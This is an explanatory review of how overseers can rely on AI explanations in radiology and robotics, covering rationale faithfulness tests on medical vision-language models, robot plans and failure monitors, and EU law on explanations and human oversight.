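Unlike a chest X-ray, a robot can keep moving while someone reads an explanation of it, so even a correct explanation can arrive too late. HEXAR takes 1.7 seconds on average to produce an explanation. Its 12-word explanation about the charger takes about 3 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If the operator needs another half a second to press the stop button, more than 5 seconds will have passed since she asked, and a robot moving at half a metre per second will have travelled about 2.6 metres.

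While the robot is moving, its motion may be the only explanation the operator has time for. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, distinguish between predictable and legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what a person expects from a robot whose goal she knows. It is legible if she can quickly infer the goal from the motion. They measure legibility at time $\tau$ by the probability that an observer assigns to the robot's true goal $g^{*}$ in context $s$, given the motion $\xi$ she has seen so far:

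$$\ell(\tau) = p_H(g^{*} \mid \xi_{[0,\tau]}, s)$$

Suppose a robot arm takes 2 seconds to reach for one of two cups, and the operator needs half a second to stop it. If the arm moves straight between the cups and turns at the last moment, she might be only 50% sure of its target for the first 1.5 seconds, and by then it is too late to stop the arm before it reaches the cup. If the arm swings towards one side from the start, she might be 90% sure after half a second, which leaves a second to spare after she reacts. But an exaggerated swing can look odd to someone who already knows the goal, so making motion more legible can make it less predictable.

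Motion can also be ambiguous. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a hesitating robot may be letting someone pass, working out a new route or failing. They recommend that a robot explicitly give way or ask for clarification when it cannot make its intention clear by moving. This gives the operator time to consider an explanation, provided the robot recognises the ambiguity and can stop safely. They have not yet tested their proposed framework in an experiment.

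### Explanations that arrive after the harm

Sometimes an explanation comes only after someone has been hurt. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a street in San Francisco. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and its planner pulled the car over instead of keeping it still. The company that operated the taxi later paid a settlement of several million dollars.

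A faithful explanation from the planner would presumably have given the misclassified situation as the reason for pulling over. That explanation would have been accurate even though the action was wrong, and a remote operator who saw nothing else might well have approved the manoeuvre. The operator would have needed to see the pedestrian, for instance on a camera, to recognise the error and keep the car from moving. Investigators could compare the software's classification with the sensor recordings only afterwards, which can help engineers prevent another accident but could not protect this pedestrian.

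## Written reasons from vision-language models in radiology and robotics

Vision-language models can answer questions about an X-ray or steer a robot, and can write reasons for their answers or actions in ordinary sentences. How far an overseer can rely on a written reason depends partly on when the model wrote it and what the system then did with it.

### When the text can affect the output

A vision-language model writes its text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the input and on what the model has already written. Let $x$ be the image, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer and $r$ the reason. If the model answers first and explains afterwards, then

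$$a \sim p(a \mid x, q), \qquad r \sim p(r \mid x, q, a)$$

If a model answers "yes, pneumonia" and then writes its reason, the written reason cannot have caused the answer, because the answer came first.

If the model reasons first, which researchers call chain-of-thought, the order is reversed:

$$r \sim p(r \mid x, q), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid x, q, r)$$

Now the reason can affect the answer, but the model could also ignore everything it has just written and answer from the image and the question alone. Only an experiment can show whether the reason affects the answer.

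Some robots split the work between two modules. A planner looks at the scene and writes an instruction $g$, and a controller turns the instruction and the camera image into a movement $u$:

$$g \sim p(g \mid x, q), \qquad u \sim \pi(u \mid x, g)$$

If the text is the planner's only connection to the controller, the planner can influence the movement only through it. This is the strongest of the three positions for the text, although a controller that also receives the camera image could still fail to follow an instruction. The instruction also doesn't explain why the planner chose it.

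An overseer cannot tell from the screen whether the model wrote its reason before or after its answer, because a product can display the reason above the answer in either case. She would have to ask the developer.

### Reasons written after the answer

*Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* (Sussan, Brawley and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from 2023, on 29 brain and nervous system cases with scans and a short clinical history. For each case, the model had to pick one of four diagnoses, give a rationale, and state what percentage of its decision came from the images and what percentage from the text. It chose the correct diagnosis in 22 cases (76%).

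On average, the model attributed 66% of each decision to the images. The average was 62.8% for correct diagnoses and 76.7% for the seven wrong ones, each of which had a figure of at least 70%. Sussan and colleagues suggest that a high figure could serve as a warning. This might work even if the percentages don't describe the model's calculations accurately, just as an unfaithful heatmap could in principle help to separate right outputs from wrong ones. But the rule is based on seven errors and one run per case. Cases with an uninformative history might also be harder to diagnose, as well as leading the model to state a higher percentage for the images, and a radiologist could then see the difficulty for herself.

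Sussan and colleagues stress that the percentages are unvalidated. Checking them would require running the same cases with only the images and with only the text. The paper cites a similar test by Albaqshi and colleagues of six models on 56 neuroradiology cases. Accuracy was 21.5% to 63.1% with images alone and 62.5% to 76.8% with images and text. The models and cases were different, but the result makes it doubtful that two thirds of a typical decision comes from the images.

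A rationale can also be false when the answer is right. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of news verification in which 25% of GPT-4's explanations gave incorrect rationales for correct labels. A radiologist who finds a mistake in a rationale therefore has reason to check the answer, but not enough to reject it.

Afroogh and colleagues also cite a neuroradiology study for a stronger claim, that GPT-4's fluent rationales acted as a sign of competence and led people to defer to wrong recommendations. Their reference leads to *Beyond the hype* (Talebi, Tong and Mofrad, 2023), whose title names GPT-3.5. In that study, the model read doctors' written requests and chose a protocol for scanning the patient's head, and a radiologist reviewed its explanations. The model saw no images, since the task comes before the scan. The review found systematic errors in the explanations for wrong choices,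 which supports the part of the claim about flawed rationales. Measuring deference, however, requires clinicians to make decisions both with and without the rationales. The same researchers have written a paper on GPT-4 and MRI protocols, which may be the one Afroogh and colleagues meant. The reader study by Kayser and colleagues, in which clinicians relied too much on written explanations, is much better evidence of deference.

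### Editing the reasoning

If a model reasons before it answers, a tester can change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, did this with two medical vision-language models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. They took their questions from VQA-RAD, a public collection of clinicians' questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans. The main results use just over 500 questions per model, nearly all yes-or-no.

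Each model first wrote its reasoning and answer. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, then changed one clinical detail in the reasoning and gave the answer that the new version implied. For example, LLaVA-Med wrote that the heart's outline appeared enlarged on one film. If the question was whether the heart was enlarged, changing "enlarged" to "normal" would change the implied answer from yes to no. Bhowal and Mahanta kept only the cases in which the implied answer differed from the original.

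They gave the edited text back to the model in two ways. In one, it appeared in the prompt as outside evidence, with an instruction to trust it. In the other, it replaced the model's own reasoning, so the model only had to continue with an answer. The table shows how often the answer changed to the one the edit implied.

| Test | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Edit presented as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
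| Edit in place of the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| The same, for edits to whether a finding is present | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| The same, for edits to left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

When a reworded version with the same clinical content replaced the model's own reasoning, only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's changed. The answers therefore depended on the clinical content. In most cases, the reasoning was a cause of the answer.

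This helps a radiologist, up to a point. If the answer depends on the statement that the heart is enlarged, and she can see that it is not, she has found a fault in what produced the answer. But the figures for left and right are low, so if she notices that the reasoning names the wrong lung, the answer may not have depended on the side at all. These figures come from only 29 questions for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma.

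The overall figures may also make the models look better than they are. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 10.7 words, and much of it probably contains the answer already. If a model writes "there is a fracture" and then answers "yes" to a question about a fracture, it is repeating itself more than reasoning. Edits that changed whether a finding was present made up about 60% of LLaVA-Med's cases and 42% of MedGemma's, and for LLaVA-Med they succeeded far more often than any other type of edit.

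The test also doesn't show where the reasoning came from. Suppose a model recognises a hospital's marker on an X-ray, writes that the right lower lung is hazy, and concludes that the patient has pneumonia. If a tester deletes the haziness from the text, the answer may well change to "no". The model would then pass because the sentence about haziness affected its answer, even though the marker led it to write that sentence. To detect the marker's influence, the tester would have to edit the X-ray itself, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped markers between images.

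Bhowal and Mahanta treat the result with outside evidence as a lower bound on how much the reasoning matters, but for MedGemma this does not hold for every type of edit. Its answers followed changes to a finding's location slightly more often when the changes were presented as outside evidence (47.2%) than when they replaced the model's own reasoning (42.1%), although the samples are small. The difference between the two tests matters to hospitals because the stronger one, which replaces the model's reasoning, requires control over how the model continues its own text. Bhowal and Mahanta had that control because both models are openly available, but a customer of a closed commercial model may be limited to the weaker test with outside evidence.

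### Removing the image and adding a misleading cue

A reason that describes an image should depend on that image. Bhowal and Mahanta replaced each scan with a plain grey picture and again presented the edited reasoning as evidence. The share of MedGemma's answers that changed rose from 55.9% with the real scan to 68.3% with the grey picture, so the model was somewhat less likely to follow false text when it had the real scan. For LLaVA-Med, the share rose only from 36.3% to 38.7%.

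Bhowal and Mahanta take the small rise as a sign that LLaVA-Med's answers retain more of what the image contributes. But the figure of 38.7% means that over 60% of the answers stayed the same when the image was removed and the text contradicted them. Those answers can hardly have depended on the image or the text. LLaVA-Med may tend to give certain answers to certain questions, which would fit its accuracy of 57.2% on yes-or-no questions.

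MedGemma was more accurate but easier to mislead. Its accuracy was 80.8% at first, 71.8% when given back its own unedited reasoning as evidence, and 47.6% when one detail in that evidence was wrong. In a hospital, an error in an earlier report could presumably have a similar effect if the prompt includes that report.

The text's stated source also made a difference. Without the instruction to trust the text, LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer 34.3% of the time when the prompt described the text as "evidence", but only 16.0% of the time when the prompt described it as the model's own earlier finding. MedGemma followed a note slightly more often when it was attributed to a senior radiologist (46.1%) than when the same note was attributed to a medical student (42.5%).

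Another kind of test adds a misleading cue to the input and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Bhowal and Mahanta report that Moll and colleagues asked models questions about chest X-rays and added fake radiologists' opinions, leaked answers and boxes drawn on the image. Text cues changed the explanations more than image cues did, and a model's accuracy poorly predicted the quality of its explanations.

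Suppose a model calls a film normal, changes its answer to "pneumonia" when the prompt includes a fake opinion that the film shows pneumonia, and justifies the new answer by describing a hazy patch. Its reasoning omits the opinion that changed the answer. The patch might still have played a part, because the opinion could have led the model to describe a patch that it then relied on. A thorough audit therefore needs both the cue test, which reveals omissions, and edits to the reasoning, which show whether the model used the reasons it stated.

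An evaluation of explanations should also include wrong answers. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) examines whether attribution methods credit the right parts of an X-ray for a model's answer, but only for questions the model answers correctly. The paper's justification is that nobody can say which region should be credited for a wrong answer. This is fair for comparing methods, but a radiologist most needs to know about explanations for wrong answers.

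Asking a model to reason before it answers can also lower its accuracy. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that both general and medical models often did worse on medical image questions from several clinical benchmarks when asked to reason first than when asked for the answer directly. By contrast, *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning* (Kayser, 2025) reports better diagnostic accuracy for chest X-ray models trained on explanations from radiology reports and prompted to reason step by step. The training may explain the difference, but a hospital should still measure accuracy again after switching the reasoning on, because the model's answers may change.

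### Robots that write a plan before they move

In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to robots. They started from OpenVLA, a vision-language model that outputs movements of a robot arm, and trained it to write, before each movement, a plan, the current step, the direction to move the arm, and the positions of the gripper and the relevant objects in the image. This raised the success rate on difficult new tasks by 28 percentage points. People could also read the text to see where an attempt had gone wrong and correct the robot in words.

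The higher success rate does not prove that the written plan governed the motion. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested explanations for why such reasoning helps. One was that learning to write about objects and steps gives the model better internal representations of the scene, whether or not it writes anything when it acts. In support of this, they found that robots that had learned to reason in training but skipped the text when acting still did considerably better than robots that had never learned to reason. The text also had some value of its own, because referring back to it helped the model use what it had learned.

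*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also describes robots that write a correct plan but then make movements that do not carry it out, especially in unfamiliar situations. In the paper's method, the robot proposes several movements and simulates the outcome of each, and a separate vision-language model chooses the one that best matches the plan. This improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods. It also makes the plan a better guide for the operator, if the simulation and the second model are reliable.

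An operator can check some of this by watching the robot. If the written plan is "move left to the cup" and the arm goes right, she sees the mismatch at once, whereas a radiologist cannot directly observe a diagnosis departing from its written reasoning. A match is less informative, because the arm might have gone left without the text, for instance if the cup was the only object on the table. A tester could check this by putting a second cup on the right, changing "left" to "right" in the plan, and repeating the trial. If the arm still goes left, the plan did not control the motion.

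A robot that explains its movements in text has to finish generating the text before it can act. The robots that skipped the text ran about three times as fast. Both kinds are awkward to supervise when an operator has only a second or two to intervene, because the fast robot gives no explanation and the slow one explains every movement.

### A surgical robot that follows written instructions

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) distinguishes models that both plan and control from models that produce sub-goals for a separate controller to carry out. SRT-H, a surgical robot from Johns Hopkins University, uses the second design (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2025).

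SRT-H performs one stage of a gallbladder removal. The gallbladder is connected to the body by the cystic duct, which carries bile, and by an artery. The robot closes both with clips and cuts between the clips, in a sequence of 17 tasks. Its high-level policy uses the camera images to produce an instruction in words, which is either the next task or a correction, such as moving an instrument slightly to one side after a poor grasp. The low-level policy uses the instruction and the images to move the instruments. A person can also give a correction in words, which replaces the high-level policy's instruction.

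Kim and colleagues tested the robot on eight gallbladders removed from pigs, and it completed the whole sequence on all eight without human help. They also found that the two-level design helped the robot recover from its own mistakes, which is evidence that the instructions affect the motion.

Eight successes out of eight is impressive for such a long sequence, but it is a small sample. A robot that failed on 30% of gallbladders would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding on eight in a row. Tissue outside the body also does not bleed or move with the patient's breathing.

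A supervising surgeon can read the instruction, which is in the vocabulary of her own profession, and know what the robot is about to do. If it reads "cut the duct" when only one clip is in place, she can stop the robot before the scissors close. If the instruction is right but the instrument is drifting, she can correct its movement in words without taking over the controls.

The instruction does not certify that the structure between the blades is the cystic duct. Surgeons sometimes mistake the main bile duct for the cystic duct, which can cause a severe injury, and a robot could make the same mistake even when its instruction is correct for that stage of the operation. Yang and colleagues use the term "semantic misgrounding" for this sort of error, in which a system attaches words to the wrong thing in the scene, and list it among the failures that can build up over a long robotic task.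 If the high-level policy outputs an instruction to clip the duct and the low-level policy puts the clip on the wrong tube, every later instruction may follow in the right order and still refer to the wrong anatomy.

The surgeon cannot try the remedy and watch the result, as an operator can with a milk carton, because nobody can undo the cut. She has to identify the duct herself from the camera image before the robot cuts. If she is unsure, she can use an X-ray with contrast dye in the bile ducts, which doesn't depend on the robot. The robot could help by stopping before each cut and marking the structure it is about to divide. The surgeon would then have a specific claim to check, although the mark would need its own test to confirm that the low-level policy cuts at the marked place.

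### Models that explain why a robot failed

The explanation can also come from a separate model. A vision-language monitor receives camera images of an attempt and a description of the task, then reports whether the robot succeeded and, if not, why. It doesn't need access to the robot's software, which makes it attractive for robots that run on a single neural network.

In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) built a monitor of this kind. They spoiled successful demonstrations in a simulator, for example by making the gripper lose its hold, turn the wrong way or reach for the wrong object. Because they had caused each failure, they knew the right explanation and could train a model to give it. The trained model explained failures better than general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, and its feedback helped other robot systems succeed more often.

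The monitor's report is an inference from footage, like a bystander's account. It can correctly state that the cup slipped without explaining why the robot's network gripped it too loosely. It can also be wrong about what happened. If the robot's hand hides the cup from the camera, the monitor may give a confident reason for an event that the footage doesn't show.

False alarms add to the difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot performs 1,000 tasks and fails at 50 of them. The monitor detects 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of the successes. The operator then receives 140 failure reports, 95 of which explain failures that never happened. If the monitor names the right cause in 80% of the other 45, then 36 of the 140 reports are correct, or about a quarter, and the rest may read just as well.

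A developer therefore has to measure how often the monitor misses failures, raises false alarms and names the right cause. The tests should take place on the robot and in the rooms where it will be used, because a robot in a kitchen will fail in ways that nobody thought to simulate. If the monitor and the robot are built on the same vision-language model, they may also make the same mistakes. If the robot mistakes a glass lid for an empty pot, for example, the monitor could do the same and report no failure, so the tests should include scenes that the robot has misread.

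Kube and colleagues faced a similar problem in their survey, which rated 324 robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, a total of 48,276 judgements. They used a language model to help with the ratings and checked its output against experts' judgements. A monitor's reports need the same kind of check, by people who watch the footage and record the cause before they read the report. Otherwise a fluent report could influence the judgements used to test it.

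To detect robot failures, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, paired a vision-language model, which judged whether the robot was making progress, with a statistical check for erratic movements. Together they detected 18% more failures than either did alone. The statistical check gives no reasons, but because it does not depend on a model's interpretation of the scene, it can raise an alarm when the vision-language model misinterprets what the robot is doing.

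## What European Union law expects of explanations

A maker may also add an explanation to its system to comply with the law. In the European Union, the main law on this is the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which places its strictest requirements short of a ban on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk in two ways:

- It is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under a product-safety law in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires a third party to assess the product before sale.
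- It has one of the purposes in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or deciding who qualifies for public benefits.

Most AI medical devices are high-risk in the first way. EU law sorts medical devices into four risk classes, and makers of devices above the lowest class generally have to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing says the vast majority of AI devices need a notified body. A chest X-ray classifier or a surgical robot will therefore almost always count as high-risk once the rules apply.

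### What the maker must provide

Article 13 requires makers to design a high-risk system so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Interpreting an output is different from knowing how the model computed it. A classifier that gives a well-calibrated probability, with clear instructions on what the number means, could satisfy this requirement without a heatmap.

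Most of Article 13 concerns the instructions for use. They must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, when appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups of people. Figures for specific groups would have exposed the age bias in Jabbour and colleagues' trial.

The instructions must also describe any technical ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output. A maker therefore has to describe a heatmap if the system includes one, but does not have to add one.

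The Act also requires this information to be correct. If the instructions state that a heatmap shows what the classifier relied on, but the map fails the weight randomisation test, the statement would be wrong and would arguably breach Article 13. This is the closest the article comes to requiring faithfulness, and it applies only to what the maker chooses to claim.

Article 14 covers human oversight. The maker must supply the system in a way that enables the overseer, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

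- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state

A heatmap could be one of the interpretation tools, but the article mentions such tools only as an example and only if they are available. A heatmap alone would also be weak protection against automation bias, since heatmaps did not clearly stop clinicians from following a biased model. But the article requires the maker to enable awareness of automation bias, not to prove that people rely on the system less, so a warning and some training material might be enough.

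Other parts of the Act could lead to a test indirectly. The maker must assess, in its technical documentation, the measures that help users interpret the output, and Article 9 requires testing against metrics the maker has defined in advance. If a maker presents its heatmap as a safeguard against wrong flags, a notified body could reasonably ask whether clinicians with the heatmap reject more wrong flags than clinicians without it. But the Act does not prescribe a reader study, a weight randomisation test, a deletion test or a pass mark for any of these.

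A harmonised standard could fill this gap. European standards bodies write such standards at the European Commission's request, and a maker who follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements in July 2026, partly because standards for the Act were delayed.

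### What the hospital must do

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system in the workplace, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

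These duties make the hospital partly responsible for whether oversight works. A radiologist who has 30 seconds per film, or who has to justify every disagreement with the AI to a manager, may lack the support or authority that Article 26 requires, however good the explanation is. But the article does not require the hospital to measure how often its radiologists accept the AI's wrong flags.

A separate rule on AI literacy, Article 4, already applies. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, it has required them only to take measures that support the development of staff's AI literacy, and they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A hospital could comply by offering a course without checking whether its clinicians can interpret a heatmap.

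### Who can demand an explanation

Article 86 gives an affected person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer. The right applies when a decision rests on the output of a high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and is one she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision-making and the main elements of the decision.

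This right covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those in the critical infrastructure category. The annex does not list reading medical images, so the right does not cover chest X-ray classifiers, mammography software, lung nodule detectors or surgical robots, unless they also have a purpose that Annex III covers.

A lung nodule detector that is high-risk only because it is a medical device falls outside Article 86 of the AI Act. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, overlooks this limit. She describes a patient whose CT scan contains a nodule that an AI has given an 87% probability of being cancer. When the patient asks why, the radiologist has a heatmap but cannot answer. Ankolekar writes that the AI Act gives patients a legal basis for requesting such explanations, and that many medical systems will be high-risk because they are regulated devices.

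A few image-based devices may fall under Annex III. The annex includes systems for emergency patient triage, which could cover software that moves a head CT to the front of the queue when it detects a possible bleed. It also includes emotion recognition, which could cover a device that infers a psychiatric patient's emotional state from video of her face.

Even for these systems, Article 86 does not require a heatmap. If triage software put a patient's scan at the back of the queue, the hospital might explain that the software had estimated a low probability of bleeding, that this estimate had determined her place in the queue, and that no doctor had looked at the scan for two hours. Unlike a heatmap of her brain, this explanation would tell her what role the AI played.

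Article 26 has a similar gap. It requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them, but only if the system is listed in Annex III. A patient whose X-ray goes through an ordinary classifier has no right under the article to know that an AI was involved.

### The postponed duties

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It changed when Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply and to which products, but did not rewrite them or Article 86. High-risk systems in Annex III must comply from 2 December 2027, and those under the product-safety laws in Annex I from 2 August 2028.

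Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because the omnibus did not postpone it. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the right will probably have little effect before then. The dates are also unclear for a medical device that falls under both annexes, such as the triage software. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, includes a rule that such a device follows the assessment procedure in medical device law, but the article on dates has no corresponding rule.

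Many older systems will be exempt from the new duties, because the Act will apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Union's explanatory recitals, this exemption covers the whole model line, including units sold later. If a maker sells the first unit of a surgical robot in July 2028, a hospital could buy an identical one in 2030 without Articles 13, 14 or 26 applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which could affect public hospitals if they count as public authorities.

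The omnibus also treats medical devices and machinery differently. Products in Section A of Annex I must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well as their own product-safety law. Almost none of the AI Act applies directly to products in Section B, so the requirements must come through their own law. Medical devices stay in Section A, while machinery moves to Section B. The Commission must write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230), and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

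The Commission must do this by delegated act, which lets it add to or amend the less essential parts of a law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, cannot edit a delegated act, but either can block it, in this case within two months.

Medical device makers may also be exempted from some AI Act requirements. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts specifying where Annex I systems are exempt because their own product law already provides equivalent protection. These exemptions could cover Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26 or 86. Medical device law has no obvious equivalent to Article 14's provision on automation bias, so that provision should be hard to remove this way.

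### A surgical robot and a factory robot

Companies whose AI systems interpret images to prevent injuries can face different rules under European Union law, even when the systems could make the same kind of mistake. For example, one company might make a surgical robot that uses its camera to stop an instrument before it touches the main bile duct, while another makes a factory robot that uses a camera to stop its arm when someone steps too close. Either system could fail to recognise a duct or a person that is partly hidden.

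| From | Surgical robot | Factory robot |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Medical Device Regulation | Machinery Directive |
| 20 January 2027 | No change | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements added for new models, including Articles 13 and 14; Article 26 for the hospital | Requirements from the delegated act; no Article 26 for the factory |

The Medical Device Regulation already requires the surgical robot's maker to provide clinical evidence, supply instructions and warnings, and reduce the risk of user error. These duties do not specifically require explanations of individual outputs.

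From August 2028, the maker of a new model will also have to tell the hospital how accurately the robot detects the duct and what could reduce that accuracy, such as blood or smoke in front of the camera. The surgeon must be able to override the system and stop it in a safe state. That may take more than a stop button, for instance if the instrument is holding a bleeding vessel closed. The notified body will check these requirements during its ordinary assessment of the device.

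For the factory robot, the Machinery Regulation will apply first. Under its new rules, a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space. Where relevant, it must also communicate "what it is going to do and why" to the operator in an understandable way. This is closer to a duty to explain individual actions than anything in Articles 13 or 14.

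The duty concerns planned actions, so its timing also suits an overseer. For example, the robot might project its path onto the floor and display "moving left to collect part". But the Regulation does not require anyone to test whether the stated reason is the real one.

The same rules require the machine to record data about safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. The data could help check an explanation, as HEXAR's logs did, but the maker has to produce them only when a national authority makes a reasoned request. An operator who wants to know why the arm did not stop has no right to the data under this provision.

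It is also not obvious which robots the rules cover. A vision system that keeps learning after installation clearly has self-evolving behaviour, but a network whose weights the maker fixed before sale may not. This criterion helps determine whether a safety component needs third-party assessment, and therefore whether it counts as high-risk. If a fixed network does not count as self-evolving, the robot's camera system could fall outside the delegated act.

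The delegated act must reflect the requirements in the section of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 and 14, as well as those on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Article 26 is not among them, so the delegated act does not have to require the factory to appoint a competent overseer with the authority to intervene. EU workplace safety rules do require employers to inform and train workers who use machinery, but do not specifically mention automation bias.

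The surgical robot may also have to communicate its planned actions to the surgeon, under a rule in machinery law that legislators wrote with factories in mind. The Medical Device Regulation requires a device that is also a machine to meet the health and safety requirements of machinery law where they address a relevant hazard more specifically than those of the Regulation itself.

### The dispute over machinery

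Industry argued that products such as machines and medical devices were already heavily regulated, and that another layer of rules would add cost and duplication. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) describes how Parliament took up this argument and tried to remove all twelve product sectors from the Act's direct application. Most member states were unsympathetic at first, but Germany, and later France and Italy, supported industry's position. The final deal removed only machinery from the Act's direct application.

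The clearest argument for the change concerns companies that build camera systems into machines. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), such a company should not have to assess the AI component under one law and the complete machine under another. The European Union justifies the change by citing possible overlaps between the two laws and the specific nature of machinery. A rule written for machines could also be more precise, because stopping in a safe state means quite different things for a press, a forklift and a robot arm, and machinery engineers have long experience of defining it.

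The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), writing in Social Europe, objects that the Act already had ways to avoid duplication, which is largely true. A maker could combine its AI risk management and quality management with the procedures required by the law covering its product, and the AI requirements formed part of the product's own assessment. These provisions weaken the argument that a company would have needed two separate assessments, though they do not remove every overlap between the laws.

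The ETUC also warns that workers face two years of uncertainty, because nobody knows how fully the Commission will carry over the safeguards. Manufacturers can meanwhile follow AI Act standards, but a standard cannot create a protection the law does not guarantee. EUROGIP agrees that the effect will depend on what the delegated act contains, and adds that the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet.

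However, the change does not itself create a two-year gap, because the high-risk requirements would not have applied to machinery before 2 August 2028 even if it had stayed in Section A. The greater risk is that machines will have no replacement rules after that date if the Commission adopts the delegated act late, or if Parliament or the Council blocks it. Under Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have applied automatically.

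In the ETUC's example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the emergency brake does not engage. The driver gets no warning, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The ETUC claims that the Machinery Regulation contains no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act. This claim is broadly right about data quality and bias, but the Regulation does require records for some AI safety systems, although the driver would have difficulty getting access to them.

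The ETUC also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude such a brake. The omnibus excluded AI used only for purposes such as convenience or performance from the definition, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An emergency brake is meant to prevent injuries, so the current definition includes it.

None of this would have given the driver an explanation in time to act. Knowing beforehand how often the system misses people who are partly hidden would have helped her more. Article 13 would require the instructions for use to include that kind of information, and the delegated act should keep that requirement.

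### Medical devices could follow machinery

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify medical device law and move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I. If it becomes law in that form before August 2028, Articles 13, 14 and 26 may never apply directly to most AI systems that read medical images.

On 1 July 2026, Parliament's lead negotiator on the MDR/IVDR revision published a draft report with more than 130 amendments, according to Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision*. Some of them concern the risk classes for software. If more diagnostic software fell into Class I, the lowest class, makers could certify it themselves and it would usually not be high-risk under the AI Act. The draft report is not expected to expand Class I software significantly, according to Arnold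 & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both the AI Act and medical device law, and to have the Commission propose rules for AI devices through delegated acts. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. Such rules could preserve some of what Article 26 requires of hospitals. The list for machinery contains nothing similar for factories.

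The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which negotiations with the Council could begin. Until a new law takes effect, a device maker has to prepare for August 2028 under the existing text.

### The data-protection route

A patient may also be able to get an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 gives people access to their personal data and, at least for such decisions, to meaningful information about the logic involved.

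The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because her finances had failed an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

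The words "actually applied" bring this judgment closer than the AI Act to requiring faithfulness. A plausible explanation that did not reflect how the system used the data would not satisfy them. But the Court did not say how to test whether an explanation reflects this. If a company claims that its explanation contains trade secrets, it has to disclose the information to a data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Such an authority could in principle ask for the results of a randomisation or deletion test.

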